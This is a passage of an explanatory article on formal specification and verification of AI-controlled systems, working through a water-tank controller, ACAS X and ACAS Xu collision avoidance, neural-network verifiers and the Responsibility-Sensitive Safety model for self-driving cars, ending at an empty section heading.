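# Formal specification of AI behaviour using mathematical and scientific models

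## What a formal specification is and what a proof about it shows

A formal specification states what a system must do, or must never do, in a language where every expression has an exact mathematical meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a computer program can check whether the system complies. Chip designers routinely use these techniques, known as formal methods, and engineers have applied them to communication protocols, device drivers and operating systems. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend them to systems that contain AI, drawing constraints from physics, economics, logic and the theory of causation.

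People can disagree about what counts as a breach of a requirement written in ordinary language, such as "the car must drive safely". A formal version might require the car to stay at least two metres from every other object while moving. This is precise but narrower than what most people mean by safety, and no proof can show whether it is the right requirement.

### The four parts of a guarantee

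Every guarantee of this kind has four parts. The system is what is being examined, such as a program, a robot or a neural network. The specification formally states the required behaviour. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. The verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

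Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional verification claim as M ⊨ P, read "M satisfies P", where M is the system and P the property. For a system that reacts to its surroundings, engineers add a description E of the environment, and the claim becomes E, M ⊨ P. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that without a world model a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. For example, it can check that a controller sends the command to shut a valve whenever the gauge reads above 90. Checking an outcome, such as that the tank never overflows, also requires some account of how water behaves. A proof about an outcome therefore shows only that the system meets its specification if the surroundings behave as the model describes.

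Many specifications concern behaviour over time. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives two basic patterns. G ¬bad ("never bad") means that the bad condition is false at every moment, and F goal ("eventually goal") means that the goal condition is true at some moment. A breach of "never bad" happens at a definite moment and can be observed, but no finite period of watching can refute "eventually goal", because the goal condition might still become true later.

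A claim that a bad condition never occurs covers unlimited time, so checking one moment after another will not prove it. The usual proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. If the invariant also rules out the bad condition, the bad condition can never occur.

### A water tank, worked in full

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and starts with 50. At the beginning of each minute a controller reads the level and either leaves the inlet valve shut or opens it for that one minute, after which the valve closes by itself. Let x be the level at the start of the minute, q the water that an open valve lets in, w the water that people draw off, and x′ the level a minute later. The world model is:

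- valve shut: x′ = x − w
- valve open: x′ = x + q − w
- limits: 0 ≤ q ≤ 10 and w ≥ 0

The controller opens the valve only when the level x, in litres, satisfies x ≤ 90. The specification is G (x ≤ 100), which means "the level never exceeds 100 litres". The proof is by induction, with x ≤ 100 as the invariant.

*Start.* The level is 50, and 50 ≤ 100.

*Step.* Assume x ≤ 100 at the start of some minute. If the valve stays shut, x′ = x − w ≤ x ≤ 100. If the valve opens, then x ≤ 90 by the rule and q ≤ 10 by the model, so x′ ≤ 90 + 10 − w ≤ 100. Either way, the level is at most 100 a minute later.

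Since the condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, it always holds. Here the invariant happens to be the same as the specification. If each opening lasted two minutes, "x ≤ 100" would no longer be strong enough as an invariant, because a level of 95 with a minute of inflow still to come leads to an overflow. The engineer would have to lower the threshold to 80 and strengthen the invariant to require x ≤ 100 always and x ≤ 90 whenever the valve has a minute left to run. Finding a condition strong enough that every step preserves it is often the hard part of a proof.

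The proof relies on nothing about the controller except its one rule. It would still hold if a neural network made the decisions for reasons nobody understood, as long as something enforced the rule. A runtime monitor, a component that checks each action during operation and can block or replace it, would do this. Here the monitor would be a few lines of code between the controller and the valve, replacing "open" with "stay shut" whenever the level is above 90. The engineer would then have to verify the monitor but not the network.

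If the water company raises the pressure so that an open valve admits 12 litres a minute, the premise q ≤ 10 becomes false. The rule still permits opening the valve at a level of exactly 90, and if nobody draws water, the level reaches 102 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the tank won't overflow. Lowering the threshold to 88 restores the guarantee, but knowing that 88 is the right number requires measuring the inflow. Other premises can fail too, such as the accuracy of the gauge. If it reads three litres low, the monitor will let the valve open at a true level of 93, and even the original inflow can then take the tank to 103.

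Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for such doubts. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will comply. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 hours for the tank.

### How verifiers work

Verification tools fall into three broad families, and all of them could handle the tank.

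Model checking is a systematic search through every state that a system can reach. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France founded the field independently in the early 1980s. With the level in whole litres, a model checker would start from 50, add every level reachable within one minute, then every level reachable from those, and stop when no new level appears. If none exceeds 100, the specification holds. Otherwise the tool returns a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in the breach. With an inflow of up to 12 litres, this might be 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 102. Clarke and colleagues report that some engineers use model checkers for the counterexamples alone. The main obstacle is what they call state explosion. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten independent tanks have about 10²⁰. Compact symbolic representations, which describe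 large sets of states by formulas, allowed researchers to verify some examples of that size, and later refinements extended this to more than 10¹²⁰ states. These methods depend on regularities in the design, and in the worst case the explosion remains.

An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011) explains how, using the formula "a is not at least 3, and either a is at least 3 or a is at least 5". The solver first replaces each arithmetic statement with a true-or-false variable, giving "not p₁, and (p₁ or p₂)". A search procedure for pure logic finds the assignment p₁ false and p₂ true. A second procedure, for arithmetic, rejects it because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3. The solver records that fact as a new constraint, searches again, finds no other assignment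 and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. To prove a claim, an engineer uses the solver to check whether the claim's negation can be satisfied. For the tank, the query is whether x ≤ 90, 0 ≤ q ≤ 10, w ≥ 0 and x + q − w > 100 can hold together. They cannot, which proves the open-valve case of the induction. If the 10 were changed to 12, the solver would produce specific values that cause an overflow.

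Even the choice of arithmetic is an assumption about the world. De Moura and Bjørner describe a binary search, a standard routine for finding an entry in a sorted list, which computes a midpoint from the sum of two positions. With signed 32-bit integers, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ overflows to −2³¹, and the program looks up a position that does not exist. An analysis will catch this bug if it models the bits, but not if it assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which the sum of two positive numbers is always positive. A Microsoft tool that combined static program analysis with a bit-precise solver found several overflow-related bugs in the company's own code.

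A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. The user states a theorem and builds a proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that search for steps. However complicated a tactic is, it must produce a complete proof in a simple core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. *Trust*, a chapter on how Lean checks proofs, explains that nobody therefore needs to trust the tactics. Proof assistants can express far more than the other two families, including claims about infinitely many cases at once, but they require more human work.

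### Certificates and the trusted base

A proof certificate records the evidence for a guarantee, so that a sceptic can check a verifier's "yes" without trusting whoever produced it. Finding a proof may take years or an enormous computation, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes how a user can shrink it. A tick mark beside a theorem shows that Lean's kernel has accepted its proof, but the tick appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof has a gap. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps. When the stakes are high, the manual recommends writing the theorem statement separately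 in a trusted setting, building the proof in isolation and running it through independently written checkers. Even then, the user relies on Lean's logic being sound, the checkers not sharing an error, and the theorem meaning what its readers take it to mean.

The base grows when a proof is about a program that will run on a real machine. Mario Carneiro, in a list that *Trust* reproduces, adds the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, including the possibility that a cosmic ray flips a bit. The best-known real example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers produced a machine-checked proof from an abstract specification down to the C code. *seL4*, their paper on that work, assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware assumption means that nobody has tampered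 with the machine, that it runs within its operating conditions, and that it behaves as the formal model predicts.

### A specification that is too weak

A guarantee can also fail despite a perfect model and a perfect proof, because the specification requires too little. Sorting a list of numbers is the standard example. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines an empty or one-element list as sorted, and a longer list as sorted if every pair of neighbours is in the proper order. If the specification requires only that a sorting program's output be sorted, a program that always returns the empty list meets it, and a proof assistant will accept a one-line proof.

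*Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes in Lean, adds the missing condition that the output must be a permutation of the input. In symbols, for every list s and every value v, count(v, sort(s)) = count(v, s). The condition compares counts because a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 keeps every distinct value but drops one of the 3s. The permutation condition is not enough by itself, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for each list of numbers.

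The tank specification has the same weakness, because a controller that never opens the valve satisfies "never above 100 litres" but leaves the house without water. The owner probably also wants G (x < 20 → F (x ≥ 20)), meaning that whenever the level is below 20 litres, it eventually recovers to at least 20. Proving this requires a rule that the controller must open the valve at low levels, as well as new facts about the world. If an open valve always delivers at least 6 litres a minute and people never draw more than 4, the level rises by at least 2 litres a minute and reaches 20 litres from empty within ten minutes. If the supply can fail, no controller can guarantee this recovery.

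In his part of *Model Checking*, Sifakis distinguishes between sound and complete requirements. Requirements are sound if some system could satisfy them all, which decision procedures can check automatically. They are complete if they leave out nothing important, but he finds no agreed definition or method for completeness. Adding a second condition is enough to complete the specification of sorting, but nobody can be sure that the requirements for a large system are complete. The developers of seL4 warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

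### Why learned systems are harder

The tank's engineer could write down the environment, the requirement and the controller in a few lines. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI makes each of these difficult. They named five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learning system, building computational engines that can handle these models and specifications, and designing systems to be correct by construction. The engines are limited by scale, and for many systems that combine software with physical motion, no algorithm can answer every verification question. Most of the difficulty, though, lies in the verifier's three inputs: the environment model, the specification and the system model. These difficulties arise, for example, in a car that brakes automatically when a camera and a neural network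 detect an obstacle.

A device driver's environment is a fixed interface, whereas the car's is a street with an unknown number of people and vehicles, which the sensors detect partially and with noise. Engineers often handle uncertainty by letting the environment do anything within stated limits, as the tank model does with q. On a street, the limits are so wide that some crash is always possible, and the verifier will keep reporting accidents that no real driver would cause. Probabilities are more realistic, but someone has to estimate them from data, and the estimates contain errors. Human behaviour is the least predictable part, and hand-written models of drivers and pedestrians miss much of its variety.

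The specification is hard to write because nobody has a formula that separates pedestrians from everything else in terms of pixels. Developers use labelled photographs instead, but these give the right answer only for a finite set of images, whereas a formal specification covers every possible input. One alternative is to specify the whole car rather than the camera's network. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can formalise safety for a vehicle even where they cannot formalise correct object detection. Engineers can express "keep a minimum distance from any object" as a formula, then work backwards to distinguish harmless detection errors, such as misreading a shop sign, from dangerous ones, such as missing a cyclist ten metres ahead.

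The learned component is too large for the methods that work on circuits. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, and the network that processes it may have tens of millions of parameters. Some systems also keep learning in use, so the system in operation is no longer the one that the engineer verified. Wing asks which properties can be stated for the network on its own, and suggests robustness and fairness. Researchers have made progress on robustness, typically by proving that small changes to the pixels leave the answer unchanged. It would be more useful to test changes in the time of day or the colour of a car, but these can alter many pixels by a large amount, which a proof about small changes does not cover.

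These difficulties make the runtime monitor attractive, because it lets engineers prove something about a small, simple component and treat the network as a black box. A monitor can also check the assumptions of the world model, for example by measuring the tank's inflow and raising an alarm when it exceeds 10 litres a minute. This is harder on the street, because checking an assumption about how fast pedestrians move requires knowing where they are, and the car locates them using the same network that the monitor was supposed to guard.

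## Aircraft collision avoidance: physics as a limit on a controller

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace a system that dates from the 1970s. The version for airliners gives pilots vertical advice only, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns.

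The requirement is unusually easy to formalise. Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If r is the horizontal distance between them and h the vertical distance, both in feet, the specification is G (|r| > 500 or |h| > 100), where G means "at all times".

The controller is much harder to analyse, because nobody wrote its rules by hand. Engineers gave an optimisation program a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. They set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, since pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. The program produced a huge table with a score for every advisory in every situation. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the entries and issues the advisory with the highest score. The table therefore trades some safety for fewer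 interruptions, and nobody can tell by reading it where the balance is wrong.

### How much height an aircraft can gain in time

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, ignored the table at first and worked out from the equations of motion when each advisory is safe. In their world model, the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft also keeps its horizontal course and speed, but its vertical speed can change. After an advisory to climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, then climbs at least that fast.

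Let a be the acceleration, v the vertical speed at the start and V the advised speed. The least height that the aircraft can gain in t seconds is:

- while it is still accelerating, t < (V − v)/a: ½at² + vt
- after that: Vt − (V − v)²/(2a)

Suppose the two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of g, about 8.05 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its gain in height after t seconds is 25t − 38.8 feet. If the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 20 seconds, the aircraft has gained about 461 feet, and the advisory is safe. If the intruder gets there after 5 seconds, the gain is about 86 feet, 14 short of the required 100. The advisory is safe only if the intruder takes at least about 5.6 seconds to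 get there.

This assumes that the pilot reacts at once. For most advisories, the model allows a delay of up to five seconds, during which the aircraft may accelerate up or down at up to g/3. In the worst case, the aircraft accelerates downwards for all five seconds. It has then lost 134 feet and is descending at 54 feet per second when the climb begins, so the same advisory needs about 30 seconds to be safe instead of 5.6. Most of the difference comes from the engineers' assumption about what the pilot does before responding, which cannot be derived from the equations of motion.

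### From one path to a proof

A pilot can comply with a climb advisory in infinitely many ways, but all of them keep the aircraft on or above the path of least climb, so the proof needs to consider only that path. An intruder is in the advisory's safe region if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet horizontally from the aircraft's position on that path or more than 100 feet below it. For descend advisories, the vertical directions are reversed.

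Jeannin and colleagues then proved that no near collision occurs if ACAS X only issues an advisory when the intruder is in that advisory's safe region. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The argument is like the one for the water tank. The invariant is that the intruder is in the current advisory's safe region. The aircraft's motion preserves it, and each new advisory must satisfy it again. The quantities in the proof are symbols, so the proof holds for any reaction time or acceleration and doesn't have to be redone when the table changes.

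The safe region is defined in terms of every future moment, which makes it awkward to compute. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out its boundary by hand, as a sequence of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the original definition. Checking an advisory against the whole future of an encounter then takes only arithmetic on the present positions and speeds. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses both descriptions as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

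### Checking 648 billion table entries

The table stores scores for a grid of 648,591,384,375 situations, each combining a height difference, a distance, the speeds of both aircraft, the angle between them and the previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at every grid point. Assuming a reaction time of three seconds, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the grid), where the table gave an advisory outside that advisory's safe region although the proof showed that another one would have been safe.

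The other 97.7% includes situations for which no available advisory could be proved safe, for instance because the aircraft are already too close, so it does not measure how often ACAS X is safe. The denominator is also open to question. In a longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) limit this check to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and still find about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

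In one of the counterexamples, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass each other after about 22 seconds. If both aircraft hold their course and speed, the pilot's aircraft will by then be about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot complies, levels off after gaining 155 feet, and passes the intruder with only 67 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

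The developers objected that many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging, but the proof assumed that the pilot would follow each advisory forever. In response, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it so. Under this definition, the number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. These cases are more worrying because, after the first advisory from the table, it may be too late to avoid the intruder.

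In one case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest follow-up advisory is to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, which doesn't get the aircraft out of the way because it is already descending at 2,000. An initial "do not descend" or "climb" would have worked.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem about safe regions, but they call their comparison with the table a thorough test. The comparison covers only the grid points, not the interpolated values between them that ACAS X uses most of the time. It also assumes perfect sensors and leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or several intruders. Finally, it assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder never reacts. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later removed part of this restriction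 by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make independent decisions and can change velocity. They proved conditions under which the pilot's aircraft always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

### ACAS Xu: solving for a neural network

The early prototype of ACAS Xu replaced the large table with 45 small neural networks that approximate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks directly. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged; otherwise it passes on zero. This rule is called ReLU, written ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

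Everything in such a network except the ReLUs is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, is very good at deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. Each ReLU is also linear once we know whether its input is positive. But 300 ReLUs, each either on or off, give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try.

Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", puts off these choices for as long as it can. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex can answer it as follows:

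1. Give each hidden unit two variables, one for what goes in and one for what comes out, and ignore the link between them for now. Set everything to zero.
2. The output is too small, so raise the first unit's outgoing value to 0.5. All the linear constraints now hold.
3. The first unit takes in 0 and puts out 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Repair this by raising its incoming value, and with it x, to 0.5.
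4. Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

To check whether the output can reach 2, the solver derives from x ≤ 1 that the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit can only reduce the total, so the output cannot reach 2. Neither question required splitting the problem into "on" and "off" cases. Reluplex does split when its repairs keep failing, and in the worst case the number of cases is still exponential, but Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

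As with any SMT solver, an engineer proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and finding none. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. The network's inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the direction θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The network outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and advises the option with the lowest score.

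Property 3, in plain words, is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict":

- if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
- then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Property 6 is that if the intruder is far away, the network does advise "clear of conflict":

- if 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000, 0.7 ≤ |θ| ≤ π, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200
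- then score(clear of conflict) < each of the other four scores

Reluplex proved both properties, but the formulas cover much less than their plain-language descriptions suggest. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help. Property 6 applies only if the intruder is at least 40 degrees off the nose and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. The two properties are useful checks that a network has learned something sensible, but satisfying them falls far short of showing that it avoids collisions.

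### Network verification in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties became a standard test for verifiers. Checking the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. In the original attempts, some took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

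Larger networks remain difficult, as four of the 2026 benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | What the tools had to check | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ten properties of small controllers | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | safety of simple control systems, including their motion | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | that small pixel changes leave an image's label unchanged | 160 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | the same, for networks trained to be easy to verify | 38 of 60 |

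The problems in the two image benchmarks were picked partly for their difficulty, so the last two rows understate what the tools can do on an average image. Even so, the networks are far smaller than the AI systems people use every day. The competition's transformers, the type of network behind language models, have two or three layers and classify about 60% of small images correctly. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of the problems set for it change only a single pixel.

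Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one answer from the winning tool that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 from the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from an unfinished tool. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote much of the code. A user who relies on a verifier's "yes" has to include the verifier in the trusted base. The organisers' long-term aim is to require a proof certificate for every "yes".

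### Proofs about real numbers, run on computers

A more basic problem affects even verifiers without programming errors. Many treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If a network adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 1 with real numbers but 0 on the computer.

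*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that someone can deliberately exploit rounding errors. A complete verifier, which is supposed to be correct in every case, had certified that small changes to certain inputs would leave a trained network's answer unchanged. Jia and Rinard developed an efficient search that found small changes that altered the answer. They also constructed networks that cause an approximate type of verifier to give wrong results. They recommend that verifiers model the rounding exactly or allow a safe margin for it, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

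The competition's rules still reflect this problem. Until 2026, organisers accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the specification's input conditions exactly. If the output breaks the specification only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers run the network on one fixed version of the software and acknowledge that a borderline case might come out differently elsewhere. A proof about ACAS Xu therefore applies to the calculation on the aircraft's computer only if the verifier has accounted for how that computer rounds.

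### From one decision to a whole flight

A correct proof of all ten properties would cover only single decisions. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the inputs to the next decision. The prototype also switches between its 45 networks according to the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height, so one encounter can involve several networks. To prove that no collision occurs, an engineer has to verify the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the equations of motion.

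In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether the prototype could let aircraft collide. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any could begin at a safe distance. Where the method failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller, and they eventually found encounters in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. Researchers had proved many individual properties of these networks, but the networks still failed to prevent collisions in those encounters.

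Closed-loop proofs are now possible for simpler systems. The Cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate defines a set of states, much as a barrier certificate does, and the verifier checks that every state in the set is safe and that the system never leaves the set. The set is an invariant like the one in the tank example, but it is learned in training rather than written by an engineer.

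Another benchmark involves a controller for a simplified drone, with equations of motion given by a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's real behaviour. This makes verification easier, but the resulting guarantee applies to this model of the drone, and how closely the real drone matches it has to be measured.

### A proved model as a runtime monitor

Since the safe regions reduce to simple arithmetic, ACAS X could also evaluate them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking the table's advisory against its safe region before it reaches the pilot, and replacing it with a safe one if necessary. They based this on ModelPlex, a method for deriving runtime monitors from a proved model.

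*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies the same method to a controller that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, so it will eventually try dangerous actions. Fulton and Platzer derive two checks from a model of the physical system and a proof that certain actions are always safe in that model. The first tests whether the proof covers the action the learner proposes. The second tests whether the model's equations of motion could have produced each new observation.

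As long as the observations fit the model, the learner may choose only among actions proved safe. Within that limit it can optimise any objective, and the safety proof covers it during and after training. Applied to ACAS X, the first check would reject the worked example's climb advisory when only five seconds remain, however high its score.

The second check fails when events don't match the model, for example when the intruder levels off mid-descent. The guarantee then no longer applies, and Fulton and Platzer let the learner try other actions. One version rewards the learner for reducing the mismatch between observations and the model, so it learns to steer back to conditions the model describes. They tested the approach in a simple simulation of a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

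Whether this helps depends on how much time is left. The monitor needs accurate sensors, and it can detect a departure only after it shows up in the observations. A learner in a simulation can keep experimenting until it recovers, but there is no time for that when two aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds.

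## Self-driving cars: careful driving written as equations

Three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. Its aim is that a self-driving car should never cause a crash. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in one, because on a busy motorway it may be surrounded by other cars and unable to escape if they all close in. A rule that kept cars a fixed distance apart, as the ACAS X specification does for aircraft, would bring traffic to a halt, because cars routinely pass within a metre or two of each other.

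*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with the difficulty of proving a car safe by test driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public expects self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars met that target, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. The researchers therefore looked for a requirement that engineers could check against the design.

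They found it in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Under the duty of care, people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case. RSS replaces that judgement with five rules:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not pull in dangerously close to another car.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when someone else fails to yield.
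4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

### How far behind is far enough

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap between two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. It uses these quantities, in metres and seconds:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the reaction time, meaning the longest the rear car takes to start braking
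- a: the most that the rear car accelerates during the reaction time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car applies after that
- b_max: the hardest braking that the front car applies
- d_min: the smallest safe gap, from bumper to bumper

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. During the reaction time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking, so the rear car needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car, meanwhile, travels v_f²/(2b_max). The gap has to make up the difference:

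d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

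Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once it is slower than the rear car, it stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic, stresses that the argument requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. If a car doing 30 m/s braked at 8 m/s² behind a car doing 20 m/s that braked at 4 m/s², with no reaction time, the formula would give a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But the cars would be closest when both were moving at 10 m/s, and the rear car would need to start 12.5 metres behind.

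When the gap shrinks to d_min, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, as with the water tank. At every moment, either the gap is safe or the car is carrying out a response it began when the gap was still just safe.

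### Choosing the numbers

Small changes to the parameters have large effects. Each row below changes one value in the example:

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Reaction time is 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The theorem is true in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. If cars are five metres long, one lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with a gap of 56.5 metres and about 1,740 with a gap of 36.3 metres. But with the shorter gap, every car must be able to brake at 6 m/s² whenever the rule requires it, even with worn tyres and a full load, and passengers have to put up with harder braking.

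The assumption about how hard the front car can brake involves a similar trade-off. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops five metres sooner, and a car that followed at exactly 56.5 metres and braked at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 6 m/s. Raising b_max prevents such crashes but increases the gap every car must keep. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should decide how much crash risk to accept to keep traffic moving. They add that the values could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry roads and ice.

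Other researchers have tried to estimate the numbers from data. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, using acceleration and braking limits inferred from their recent paths instead of fixed in advance. This makes the predictions more realistic and less cautious. But these data describe how people drive, so if most drivers on a road follow too closely, a rule fitted to their behaviour will treat that as normal.

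Designers can also lengthen the reaction time unintentionally. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send part of their computing elsewhere. If offloading added 0.2 seconds to the reaction time in the example, the safe gap would grow from 56.5 to 63.2 metres.

### The argument that nobody crashes

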